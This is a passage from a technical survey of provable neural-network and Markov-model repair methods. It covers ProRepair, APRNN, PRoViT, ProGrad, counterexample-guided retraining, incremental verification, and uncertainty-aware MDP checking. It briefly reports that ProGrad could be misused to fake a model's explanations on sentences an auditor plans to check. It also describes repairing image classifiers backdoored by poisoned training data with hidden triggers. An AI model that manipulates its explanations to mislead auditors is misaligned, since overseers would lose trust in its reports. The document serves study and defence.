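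ProRepair is a provable repair method, and its guarantee comes entirely from step 4. Step 3 is ordinary training with a well-chosen target. Unlike APRNN and PREPARED, ProRepair doesn't look for the smallest change to the weights.

Ma and colleagues applied ProRepair to 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate Property 2. For these networks, they also used a slower verifier that can settle any case given enough time. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking 4.4 seconds on average and dividing the inputs into between 22 and 445 regions. APRNN, the best earlier method, repaired 8. A version of ProRepair that always cut the widest input, without also considering each input's effect on the output, repaired 34 and took 7.5 seconds on average.

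The figure of 8 depends partly on how Ma and colleagues set up APRNN. One of the networks it failed to repair in their comparison is N₂,₉, which Tao and colleagues had repaired with APRNN for five properties at once. Tao and colleagues had divided the input space into 27,600 pieces, while Ma and colleagues gave APRNN just over 500.

The 36 successes also do not show that the repaired networks still work. The training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public, and Ma and colleagues report no accuracy for these repairs. A network that advised "clear of conflict" for every input would satisfy their version of Property 2, although it would never avoid a collision. A designer would have to check the other safety properties again, as with a repaired Markov chain.

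### Accuracy lost in repair

Even in the small network, a repair affects inputs that no requirement covers. Tao and colleagues' repair for the two intervals lowers the output at x = 4 from 0.5 to 0.225. In a classifier, changes like this can turn correct answers into wrong ones. The papers on provable repair call the resulting loss of accuracy *drawdown* and measure it on ordinary test data that the repair did not use.

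The table gives some of Ma and colleagues' results for pointwise repair, as percentages of ordinary test images classified correctly. In the first three rows, an attacker has tampered with the training data so that a hidden trigger in an image makes the network choose the wrong label. The repair has to correct 50 images with the trigger. In the last row, it has to correct 100 foggy images of digits.

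| Network and images | Before repair | PRDNN | APRNN | ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, everyday objects, white-square trigger | 93.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 90.5 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs, blended trigger | 98.5 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 97.2 |
| VGG11, traffic signs, blended trigger | 97.6 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 96.7 |
| Small digit classifier, fog | 96.3 | 89.4 | 93.7 | 94.5 |

Every repair in the table satisfied its property. In the third row, the network repaired with APRNN classified all 50 listed images correctly but misclassified nearly 95 per cent of ordinary traffic signs. ProRepair preserved accuracy much better in the second and third rows, though it lost the most accuracy in the first.

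The results of PRDNN and APRNN also depend on which layer the user changes. Ma and colleagues tried to choose the best layer for each program, but they reported worse results for APRNN than Tao and colleagues, its developers, did. Across several digit classifiers and 15 kinds of image corruption, Ma and colleagues found an average loss of 9.0 percentage points for APRNN, 10.4 for PRDNN and 1.8 for ProRepair. In Tao and colleagues' tests with foggy digits, APRNN lost between 1.3 and 2.7 points on three classifiers.

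A repair that loses no accuracy may be of little use. Tao and colleagues include a lookup table in their comparison, which stores the listed images with their correct labels and leaves the network unchanged. It satisfies any pointwise property instantly and loses no accuracy, but it corrects no other images. REASSURE behaves almost the same way. In the fog experiment reported in the table, the original network classified 23 per cent of *other* foggy images correctly, and REASSURE left this figure unchanged. It rose to 30 per cent with PRDNN, 56 per cent with APRNN and 82 per cent with ProRepair. ProRepair's gain suggests that it corrected something common to foggy images, but the guarantee covers only the 100 listed images.

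Region-wise repair can also reduce accuracy. In repairs for local robustness on digit images with up to nine varying pixels, accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points with APRNN and 0.4 with ProRepair. With 16 varying pixels, APRNN failed in 2 of 20 attempts and reduced accuracy by up to 20 points in the others. ProRepair still took less than a second and barely changed the accuracy.

### How large a network the methods can handle

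ProRepair can handle larger regions than APRNN because it doesn't have to list their corners, but it still needs a verifier to prove the result. According to Ma and colleagues, verifiers that always reach a definite answer can handle networks with hundreds of units, while those that rely on approximate bounds can handle about 100,000. The bounds also become looser as more inputs vary. On small colour photographs, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts with 20 varying inputs and in 41 of 50 with 160. When Ma and colleagues replaced its verifier with one that calculates simpler bounds, it succeeded in 49 attempts with 20 inputs and none with 160.

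In one experiment, ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, each by at most 0.001. The earlier tests on digits allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

Pointwise repair can handle much larger networks because the earlier layers can stay fixed and each listed input adds only one set of conditions. Tao and colleagues used APRNN to correct 50 misclassified photographs in ResNet152 and VGG19, image classifiers with 60 million and 144 million parameters. Each repair took between half an hour and just over an hour, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks.

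The problem is simplest when only the last layer changes. The inputs to that layer are then fixed for each listed image, so every label's score is linear in the unknown weights, whatever kind of units the earlier layers contain. Nawas, Tao and Thakur use this linearity in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* to repair vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier whose other layers APRNN cannot repair.

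Even the last layer can be too large for a linear programme. With 768 inputs and 1,000 labels, it has 769,000 weights and biases, and each image adds 999 comparisons between the correct label and the others. Nawas and colleagues change only the weights and biases for labels that occur in the list of images to correct. If there are 50 such labels, this leaves 38,450 unknowns. For each image, they require the correct label to score higher than the other 49 and higher than any label scored before the repair. The scores of the remaining 950 labels don't change, so the correct label has the highest score.

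The program PRoViT corrected 2,000 images in 24 minutes and lost 0.12 points of accuracy. The standard linear programme ran out of memory above 700 images. In the same study, repairing only the last layer did not work well for other kinds of image classifier.

The inputs that these proofs cover differ widely:

| Network | Method | Property proved | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu N₂,₉ | APRNN | Five safety properties | The entire valid input space |
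| 36 ACAS Xu networks | ProRepair | Property 2 | Every input in the property's region |
| Digit classifier | ProRepair | Correct label | Every image within 0.001 per pixel of one image |
| ResNet152 and VGG19 | APRNN | Correct label | 50 images |
| Vision transformer | PRoViT | Correct label | 2,000 images |

### Language models and constraints on gradients

For language models, choosing the property is also difficult. Local robustness is one option. Tao and Thakur use PREPARED to make BERT, an older language model, locally robust when it classifies the sentiment of a text. They can limit the repair to the last few layers, so the size of the linear programme depends only on those layers.

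In 2025, Tao and Thakur applied a related method to newer models. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* constrains a network's *gradient*, which measures how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. Their program, ProGrad, fixes the activation pattern as APRNN does. The gradient is then a product of the weights along the active units, so it is linear in one layer's weights if the other layers' weights are fixed. In the small network, the gradient at x = −1.5 is 0.5w, which is −0.5 before repair. If it must be at least −0.2, the condition is w ≥ −0.4.

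Some methods use gradients to explain a language model's prediction. One of these, *integrated gradients*, scores each token (a word or part of a word) by its influence on the prediction. It averages the gradients at points between a neutral input and the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.

Tao and Thakur applied ProGrad to Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They chose sentences whose sentiment the small model misclassified but an eight-billion-parameter model from the same family classified correctly. The repair had to bring each token's influence score, on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the larger model's score.

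| Model | Sentences | Allowed difference | Scores within it before | After | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 0.05 | 25% | 100% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 200 | 0.1 | 38% | 100% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 0.05 | 27% | 100% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 0.1 | 36% | 100% | 85.9% | 88.1% |

The accuracy figures come from separate sentences in the same collection. The repairs took between 9 and 32 minutes. Two common training methods, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, brought at most 67 per cent of the scores within the allowed difference and usually lowered accuracy.

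ProGrad's guarantee covers only the influence scores for the 100 or 200 listed sentences, and the constraint doesn't require the model to classify those sentences correctly. After the repair, Llama still misclassified about 40 per cent of the separate sentences. Tao and Thakur also warn that someone could use the method to tamper with a network's explanations. For instance, a developer could make a model appear to base its answers on acceptable words for the sentences an auditor plans to examine.

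## Retraining neural networks on counterexamples

*Counterexample-guided repair* finds an input that violates the property, trains the network to handle that input correctly, and repeats this until no violation remains. It uses ordinary training, whereas the methods in the previous section limit how the weights can change so that a program can calculate the new weights or prove the result. It adds new records to the training data, unlike data repair, which deletes or reweights existing ones.

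Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. Train the network without regard to φ.
2. Search for an input that violates φ. If there is provably none, stop.
3. Add the input to a list of counterexamples.
4. Retrain the network so that it gives permitted outputs for every input on the list, with as little loss of performance as possible. Return to step 2.

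The simplest way to carry out step 4 is to add the counterexamples to the training set. This requires a correct output for each one, but a property may rule out some outputs without determining which of the others is correct. The alternative is to add a penalty to the training loss. If an output must be at least 0 and is −0.2 at a counterexample, the penalty is 0.2 times a chosen weight. SpecRepair, the program that Boetius and colleagues use for most of their experiments, uses such a penalty.

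### Verifiers and falsifiers

Step 2 can use two kinds of program. A *falsifier*, such as BIM, only searches for violations. BIM starts from a random input and repeatedly changes it a little to bring the output closer to a violation. Boetius and colleagues run it from ten starting points. If all ten searches fail, a counterexample may still exist.

A *verifier* covers the whole input region and either returns a counterexample or proves that there is none. Only a verifier can end the loop with a guarantee. A falsifier can save time in the earlier rounds, when violations are still easy to find.

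This definition assumes that the verifier always returns an answer. If an incomplete verifier such as Verisig returns no answer, the loop has neither a counterexample to train on nor a proof that would allow it to stop.

Verifiers also differ in which counterexample they return. An *early-exit* verifier stops at the first one it finds, while an *optimal* verifier continues until it finds the input with the largest violation. Most available verifiers are early-exit.

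### Three rounds by hand

Boetius and colleagues use a model with one parameter, θ, to show why this difference matters. The model outputs θ − x, which must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The best repair is the one with the smallest absolute value of θ, which is θ = 1. Training without the property gives θ = 0.

Suppose that an early-exit verifier returns x = 1/6 in the first round. The output there is −1/6, and the cheapest way to correct it is to raise θ to 1/6. The next two rounds work in the same way:

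| Round | θ before | Counterexample x | Output at x | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | −1/20 | 3/10 |

If the verifier continues this pattern, θ is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) after N rounds. It approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1, although every counterexample is genuine and every retraining step finds the best solution. The violations that the verifier reports also shrink, even though the repair is far from complete. In round 100, the violation is only about 0.0001, but the output at x = 1 is still about −0.51.

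An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round. Retraining would then set θ to 1, and the next check would prove the property.

A safety margin also solves the problem here. If retraining has to raise the output at each counterexample to 0.01 instead of 0, θ increases by more than 0.01 in every round, so the loop ends within 100 rounds whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. SpecRepair uses such a margin, which Boetius and colleagues set to 0.0001.

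### When the loop is certain to end

Boetius and colleagues treat repair as a problem in *robust optimisation*, which means finding parameters that minimise an objective while meeting infinitely many conditions, here one for each input in the region. Step 4 solves an easier problem that includes only the conditions for the inputs on the list.

If the loop ends and each retraining step finds the smallest repair for the conditions it is given, the final repair is the smallest possible. A repair that meets all the conditions can't be smaller than the smallest one that meets some of them, and the final network meets them all. Gradient descent doesn't normally find the smallest repair, so in practice the loop proves φ but doesn't prove that the repair is the smallest.

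Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the input region and the verifier:

| Model | Input region | Verifier | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Optimal | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit | Box | Optimal | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Optimal | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Optimal | No |
| Any of these, in general | Any | Early-exit | No |

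The first two rows assume that φ is a linear condition on the output. The largest violation of a linear model is then always at a corner of the region. If the verifier returns the same corner twice, retraining has already corrected the model's output there, so the property holds and the loop stops. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the loop needs at most 33 runs of the verifier. A single ReLU or sigmoid unit isn't linear, but its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases. The largest violation can therefore also be found at a corner, provided the verifier picks a corner when several points are equally bad.

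For the fourth row, Boetius and colleagues construct a small network with one parameter θ and two outputs, max(−θ, 0) and max(θ − x, 0). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number x, and the cost is the first output. Setting θ to −1 satisfies the property at a cost of 1, but any positive θ has a cost of 0, so the loop tries those values first. If θ is 5, the verifier can return x = 5, where both outputs are 0. Retraining then raises θ to 6, the verifier returns x = 6, and the loop continues forever, moving θ further from the solution each round.

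If x could only range from 0 to 10, the same loop would end at θ = 11. A bounded region prevents this kind of failure because the counterexamples can't grow without limit. But the argument about corners doesn't apply to a neural network, because its largest violation can be anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. Whether the loop terminates is therefore still an open question for neural networks on bounded regions, the case that matters most in practice.

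A safety margin gives a partial answer. Suppose that retraining always achieves a margin of m at every point on the list, and that changing each input by at most d never changes a network's margin by more than Ld. A new counterexample must then differ from every earlier one by more than m/L in at least one input. A bounded region can hold only finitely many such points, so the loop must end, even with an early-exit verifier. However, the resulting limit on the number of rounds is far too large to be useful. With five inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and m = 0.0001, the limit is 10²⁰ rounds.

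### What happens in experiments

Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier by running the same program, ERAN, in both modes. In one task, a digit classifier had to be locally robust around 25 images at a time, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. In another, 34 ACAS Xu networks had to avoid giving "clear of conflict" the *worst* score, which is a weaker form of Property 2 than the one in the previous section. A third task required local robustness from a small network that predicts whether two particles will collide.

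The slides for Boetius and colleagues' conference talk give the percentage of repairs in which each verifier did better. The rest either failed with both verifiers or counted as ties, which include differences of up to 30 seconds.

| Task | Repairs | Early-exit faster | Optimal faster | Early-exit needed fewer rounds | Optimal needed fewer rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50 | 86% | 6% | 20% | 56% |
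| ACAS Xu | 34 | 97% | 0% | 18% | 79% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 10% | 9% | 28% | 56% |

The optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, as expected from the one-parameter model, but each round took so long that the early-exit verifier was generally faster on the larger networks. All the ACAS Xu repairs succeeded within the three-hour limit with the early-exit verifier, compared with 82.5 per cent with the optimal verifier. The optimal verifier's failures probably account for the 18 per cent in the table. If so, the early-exit verifier never needed fewer rounds when both repairs finished.

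The failed repairs ran out of time or couldn't remove the counterexamples by retraining, and none of them took an unusually large number of rounds. The endless sequence in the one-parameter model requires a verifier that keeps returning unhelpful inputs, which real verifiers don't seem to do. SpecRepair's margin may also help prevent such sequences.

The repairs had little effect on performance. The digit classifier had an accuracy of 97 per cent before repair and a median of 97.5 per cent after repair with the early-exit verifier. For ACAS Xu, Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired network with the original on more than 24 million inputs, leaving out known violations, and found a median agreement of 99.6 per cent. Agreement measures how much of the original behaviour the repair kept, whether or not that behaviour was correct.

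Falsifiers helped in some tasks but not others. On the digits, the fastest method in 70 per cent of cases was to start with BIM and switch to the early-exit verifier when BIM found no more counterexamples. BIM was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found larger violations. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples, although every network violated the property. A second falsifier, SpecAttack, found them quickly but sometimes increased the number of rounds or slowed the final verification.

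Some simple models can be repaired without the loop. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear models that predict the position of a number in a sorted list of 190,000. The prediction had to be within 100 places of the true position. Each condition covers an interval of numbers, so checking the two ends is enough, and a standard solver can find the best repair directly. The solver repaired 72 per cent of the models, compared with 58 per cent for SpecRepair and 30 per cent for Ouroboros, an earlier program that adds counterexamples to the training data. The solver fails only when no repair exists (apart from a small allowance for rounding), so SpecRepair and Ouroboros both missed possible repairs. SpecRepair was limited to two rounds and Ouroboros to five, and more rounds might have narrowed the gap.

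### Adding misclassified images to the training data

Earlier work retrained networks on counterexamples without using a verifier to find them. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) did this for a neural network that detects cars in road scenes. A program places up to three cars on a background image and varies their positions, the brightness and other settings. Because the program places the cars itself, it has the correct answer for every image. It adds images that the detector gets wrong to the training set for retraining.

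The original detector had a precision of 98.5 per cent on ordinary test images, so almost all the cars it reported were real. On a mixed set of counterexamples, its precision was 64 per cent. Standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs the existing training images, raised this to 70 per cent. Adding counterexamples to the training set raised it to between 77 and 80 per cent, depending on how the program chose the settings.

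Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the process for three rounds. They trained on half the counterexamples from each round and kept the other half for testing. The table shows the precision of the best detector from each round, in per cent.

| Detector | Ordinary images | Round 1 counterexamples | Round 2 counterexamples | Round 3 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 | 69.6 | – | – |
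| After round 1 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 59.2 | – |
| After round 2 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
| After round 3 | 99.7 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 87.9 |

The last figure in each of the first three rows is low because the program selected those images for the errors that this detector made on them. The final row shows some forgetting, as precision on the counterexamples from the first two rounds fell slightly even though similar images from those rounds were still in the training set. All four detectors trained in the third round, each with a different number of new images, were less precise on these older counterexamples than the best detector from the second round. Performance on ordinary images continued to improve, so it didn't reveal the forgetting.

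Finding enough counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They regard the increasing search time as an informal measure of increasing assurance, but it also depends on the search method. Random sampling found 103 errors in 10,000 attempts on the original detector, while a search that concentrated on settings common in earlier errors found 329. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that includes the same kind of augmentation and offers a choice of sampling methods.

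### Verifying a network again after a small change

When the loop uses a verifier, it must verify the network again in every round, even if retraining has barely changed the weights. *Incremental verification* reuses work from an earlier run. Most modern verifiers use *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds on the network's output and, if the bounds are inconclusive, choose a ReLU unit and consider separately the cases where it is on and off. Repeating this produces a tree of cases. The property holds if the bounds prove it in every final case.

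*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), by Ugare and colleagues, was the first work to use the tree from one network to verify another with the same architecture and similar weights, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). The new run can start from the final cases of the old tree. These still cover every possibility, because each unit must be either on or off whatever the weights are, but the verifier has to calculate new bounds for each case. A tree with 1,000 final cases has 999 earlier ones, so skipping those saves about half the calculations if the old divisions still work. After a large change in the weights, the verifier may have to divide many cases again.

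In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier that records a combination of units being on and off as a *conflict* when it proves that the combination can't lead to a violation. If the verifier later divides the input region into smaller parts, it can skip that combination in all of them.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse on 680 verification problems from a counterexample loop that was training a network to certify that a spacecraft would dock safely. In the 491 problems that required dividing the input region, it reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. The proof that conflicts remain valid holds only while the weights stay the same, so the method speeds up verification within each round, but the verifier has to discard its conflicts after retraining.

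### Retraining compared with solving for weights

Retraining can change every layer at once and doesn't require the conditions on the weights to be linear. ProRepair combines the two approaches by training the early layers towards calculated targets.

Nobody can predict how many rounds of retraining a repair will take. Failure to remove a counterexample doesn't show that no repair exists, since different training settings might have succeeded. A linear programming solver, by contrast, either finds a solution or proves that none exists under the chosen restrictions. Retraining can also undo earlier behaviour, as it did for the car detector. Keeping all the old counterexamples in step 4 protects those inputs if retraining succeeds, but not the inputs around them.

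Two papers from 2026 avoid retraining the whole system. The first, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026), considers a controller that has a proof of safety but then meets a new obstacle. The proof is a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. At every safe state, the value of B at the next state must be at most λ times its current value, for some λ between 0 and 1. B therefore stays at or below 0 from any starting state, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

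The certificate is a neural network, which designers usually train with a counterexample loop. Lv and colleagues keep the old certificate and controller except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, they first try to adjust the certificate by linear programming. If this fails, they adjust the controller as well, and retrain both within the box only as a last resort. They also check that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

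In tests with four systems and five new obstacles, this method succeeded every time, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. Where retraining succeeded, the local repair was on average 17.3 times as fast. The controllers' reward was on average 16.2 per cent lower than the original policy's.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) keeps the loop but replaces its retraining step. Its method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The verifier calculates which states the system could reach over time. If any are unsafe, ReachECO looks for different actions that would avoid them. When it is already too late to intervene at one time step, it tries the step before, and so on. For example, a car close to an obstacle may be going too fast to stop,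 so the repair has to make it brake earlier.

Each repair adds constraints that all later repairs must also satisfy. ReachECO changes the controller's actions only in the cells concerned. Kresse and colleagues report successful repairs on three simulated control tasks. They also prove that the procedure always ends, although it may end with the answer "unknown". This guarantee depends on the finite number of cells, so it doesn't extend to ordinary neural networks with continuous inputs and outputs.

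## What the guarantee covers

For a Markov chain, the guarantee is a model checker's proof that the repaired chain M′ = (S, s₀, P′, L) satisfies the property φ as written. The proof assumes that the states S, the labels L, the possible transitions and every probability the repair left unchanged are correct. If the real system differs from M′ in any of these, it may violate φ.

| Repaired object | What the final check proves | What it covers | What it assumes |
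|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain or MDP | A probability or expected total is within its bound | All paths and, for an MDP, all policies if the property is demonic | The states, the transitions and the unrepaired numbers are correct, and the system can adopt the repaired ones |
| Model relearned from changed data | The same, for the new model | The same | As above, and the dropped records were wrong or recorded behaviour that the designers can change |
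| Reward | The policy that is optimal for the new reward satisfies φ | All paths under that policy from the initial state | The transition probabilities are correct, and the controller follows that policy |
| Controller network | Every run from a verified region meets the requirement | Starting states in verified regions; elsewhere there are only simulations | The equations of motion are correct |
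| Other neural network | Every output is in the permitted set | The listed inputs, or every input in a region | The region contains the real cases of interest, and the deployed network computes what the verifier analysed |

### Controllers and descriptions

Whether a repair makes a system safer depends on what the changed numbers stand for. Suppose a delivery robot met an obstacle on 40 of 400 recorded runs, so its model has a hazard rate of 0.10. When the robot meets an obstacle, it either drives on and collides, with probability r, or stops and abandons the run. The designers can set r, which is now 0.8, so the probability of a collision is 0.10r = 0.08. The requirement allows at most 0.05.

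Lowering r to 0.5 changes the controller, and the robot collides less often. Lowering the hazard rate to 0.0625 also makes the property true, but it changes only the model's description of the environment, and the robot still meets as many obstacles as before. Measured by the usual sum of squares, the change to the hazard rate is about 0.0014 and the change to r is 0.09. An optimiser that can change both would lower the hazard rate to about 0.063 and leave r almost unchanged, because a small change in the hazard rate affects the result eight times as much as the same change in r.

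Limiting which states are controllable prevents this. If the robot's model has a separate state for "obstacle ahead" and only that state is controllable, the repair has to lower r.

The restriction doesn't help if one transition combines the behavior of the controller and its surroundings. A simpler model might have a single transition from the start state to a collision, with probability 0.08. If the start state were controllable, the repair could lower this probability to 0.05, but the result wouldn't show whether the robot should stop more often or the world should contain fewer obstacles. The designer has to split the transition in two or write its probability as 0.10r.

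A change to the controller can also alter numbers that the repair treats as fixed. If a car brakes more often, the drivers behind it may keep a greater distance, which the old traces would not show. Data repair is harder to restrict in this way, because dropping a trace affects every probability estimated from it.

### Estimation error and safety margins

Even when the right states are controllable, the repair depends on estimates of the rest of the model. For the robot, the smallest repair is r = 0.5, which makes the collision probability 0.05 if the hazard rate is exactly 0.10. An estimate from 400 runs is about as likely to be too low as too high, so this repair has roughly an even chance of failing in the real system. If the true rate were 0.12, the robot would collide on 6 per cent of runs.

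The standard error of the estimate is √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, so a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.015, or 0.125. To keep 0.125r at or below 0.05, r has to be about 0.40 instead of 0.5. Across many data sets of this size, a limit calculated this way would be at or above the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

More data reduce the margin slowly. If the hazard rate were the same in 4,000 runs, the upper limit would be about 0.108 and r could be 0.46. With 40,000 runs, r could be 0.49.

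This problem affects repaired models more than models that pass their first check comfortably. Minimising the change leaves the repaired model at the edge of what the property allows, where any error in the wrong direction causes a violation. The message sender from the first section is an extreme case. Its repair shifted only 0.0001 of probability, but ten failures in 1,000 transitions are consistent with a failure probability of up to about 0.017. A repair that allowed for a failure probability that high would have to shift about 70 times as much.

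### Interval and convex Markov models

In a larger model, many estimates can be wrong at once, and it may not be obvious which direction is dangerous for each. The general remedy is to replace each set of transition probabilities with a set of plausible alternatives and require the property to hold for all of them. Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, showed how to check such models efficiently. Their method accepts several kinds of set:

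- An *interval* set gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit.
- A *likelihood* set contains every distribution under which the observed transitions are not too improbable. It is usually smaller than the corresponding intervals, because it excludes combinations in which several probabilities are extreme together.
- An *ellipsoidal* set approximates the likelihood set with a simpler shape.

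All three are convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member. The check assumes that an opponent, called *nature*, picks the worst distribution from the set each time the system visits a state.

For intervals, the worst choice is easy to find. Suppose a state has three possible successors, whose probabilities of an eventual collision are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The intervals for reaching them are 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and 0.5 to 0.6. Each successor first gets its lower limit, which leaves a probability of 0.2 to distribute. As much as possible goes to the most dangerous successor, raising its probability to 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the next, raising its probability to 0.3. The worst-case probability of a collision is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13.

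The values at the next states also depend on nature's choices there, so the checker has to solve for all states together. Doing this directly requires a condition for every distribution in each set, and there are infinitely many. Puggelli and colleagues replace these with a small number of conditions for each state and action by using duality, the technique Bartocci and colleagues used to prove repairs impossible. The check then takes polynomial time for formulas without time limits. With a time limit, the work also grows in proportion to the number of steps.

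Experiments by Puggelli and colleagues show how much small uncertainties can matter. In Zeroconf, the address protocol from an earlier section, a new device has to find a free address before a deadline. With uncertainty in the rate of lost messages, the worst-case probability of missing the deadline was up to about ten times the figure from the exact model. With uncertainty about the choice of address as well, it was up to about fifteen times that figure.

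In another experiment, four processes use coin tosses to agree on a value. A design parameter R sets how far a shared counter must move before a process decides. In the exact model, raising R increases the guaranteed probability that all four settle on a particular value. But if one process may use a coin that is biased by as little as 1 per cent, raising R soon lowers that probability. A repair that raises R based on the exact model could therefore reduce the probability it was meant to increase.

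Ghosh and colleagues cite this work as a way to modify convex MDPs so that they satisfy PCTL formulas, but the algorithm only checks whether they do. To use it for repair, an engineer can tighten the bound in the optimisation, check the result against the sets, and tighten the bound further if the check fails. For the robot, this means lowering the target from 0.05 to 0.04, which gives r = 0.40.

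Like parameter lifting, the method treats states as independent even when they share a parameter, which can make the result too pessimistic. Accounting for shared parameters makes the problem harder. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking whether a system reaches a target takes polynomial time if each transition probability may independently be off by up to ε, but it establishes no polynomial bound for systems with shared parameters.

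### Learning the sets from data

The usual way to learn an interval model is to count transitions and calculate a confidence interval for each probability. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) explains that the permitted chance of error has to cover all the intervals together. If the whole model may be wrong with probability δ, each interval may be wrong with probability δ divided by the number of probabilities to estimate. If the robot's model has 20 such probabilities and δ is 0.05, each interval may fail with probability 0.0025, which raises the upper limit on the hazard rate to about 0.142 and lowers r to about 0.35. If an action is never taken in some state in the data, every transition for that state and action gets the interval from 0 to 1.

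Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this pessimism by using known connections between the probabilities. In one of their examples, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable channels. The chance that a message arrives depends on the rover's position in a known way, but the reliability of the channels is unknown. An interval learned for this chance at one position limits the possible reliabilities, which also narrows the estimates for other positions. Parametric Markov chains for repair often contain the same kind of connections, because their states share unknowns.

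The largest version of this example has 1.7 million states. After 100,000 simulated runs, separate intervals placed the best policy's probability of success only between 0 and 0.877. Using the connections narrowed the range to between 0.599 and 0.635, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Both calculations took less than 40 minutes.

Sometimes no single set of parameters fits all the learned intervals. If the assumed connections are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so a failure to fit is evidence that the model's structure is wrong. Separate intervals can't reveal this problem because they always contain the observed frequencies.

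Engineers often collect data in stages, which can invalidate the stated confidence. A 95 per cent interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If engineers recalculate it after every batch of runs and stop when the repair passes, each recalculation is another chance to be misled. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, report that most earlier work on learning MDPs to a required precision contains this error, which invalidates the correctness proofs.

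They replace the intervals with *confidence sequences*, which are series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value however long sampling continues. An engineer can therefore stop sampling at any time. Their program needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the best earlier method, partly because it accounts for the relationship between successive estimates from the same growing data set.

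Two related approaches also give statistical guarantees. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes a method that learns the probabilities for each interacting part of a system separately, which requires fewer samples than learning the whole system at once. Badings (2025) assumes a probability distribution over the unknown parameters and verifies the model at values sampled from it, so the guarantee applies to most of that distribution instead of to every value in a set.

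### Missing transitions and states

Confidence intervals allow for inaccurate probabilities, but the model may also lack a transition that the real system can make. If 400 visits to a state include no transition to a collision, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of that transition is still about 0.0075. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the probability as zero, and model repair then leaves it at zero.

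For properties with no time limit, a very unlikely transition can decide the result. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands on heads. The probability that this eventually happens is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails can show which case applies. A guarantee must therefore also assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, the chance of missing a transition with that probability in 400 visits to its starting state is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent.

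A missing *state* is a more serious problem, because no interval in the model refers to it. If the robot's designers never considered stairs, the model has no state for the robot falling down them, and the probability of such a fall is zero in every repaired version. All the learning methods described above take the list of states as given. More runs help only if someone notices an observation that fits none of the states.

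### Properties that hold trivially

A model can also satisfy a property for a reason that its designers didn't intend. For example, a model without obstacles satisfies the requirement that whenever the robot meets an obstacle, it eventually stops, whatever the controller does. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant first formally defined this fault, called *antecedent failure*, in 1994. Later work generalised it to *vacuity*, where a formula holds and some part of it has no effect on the result.

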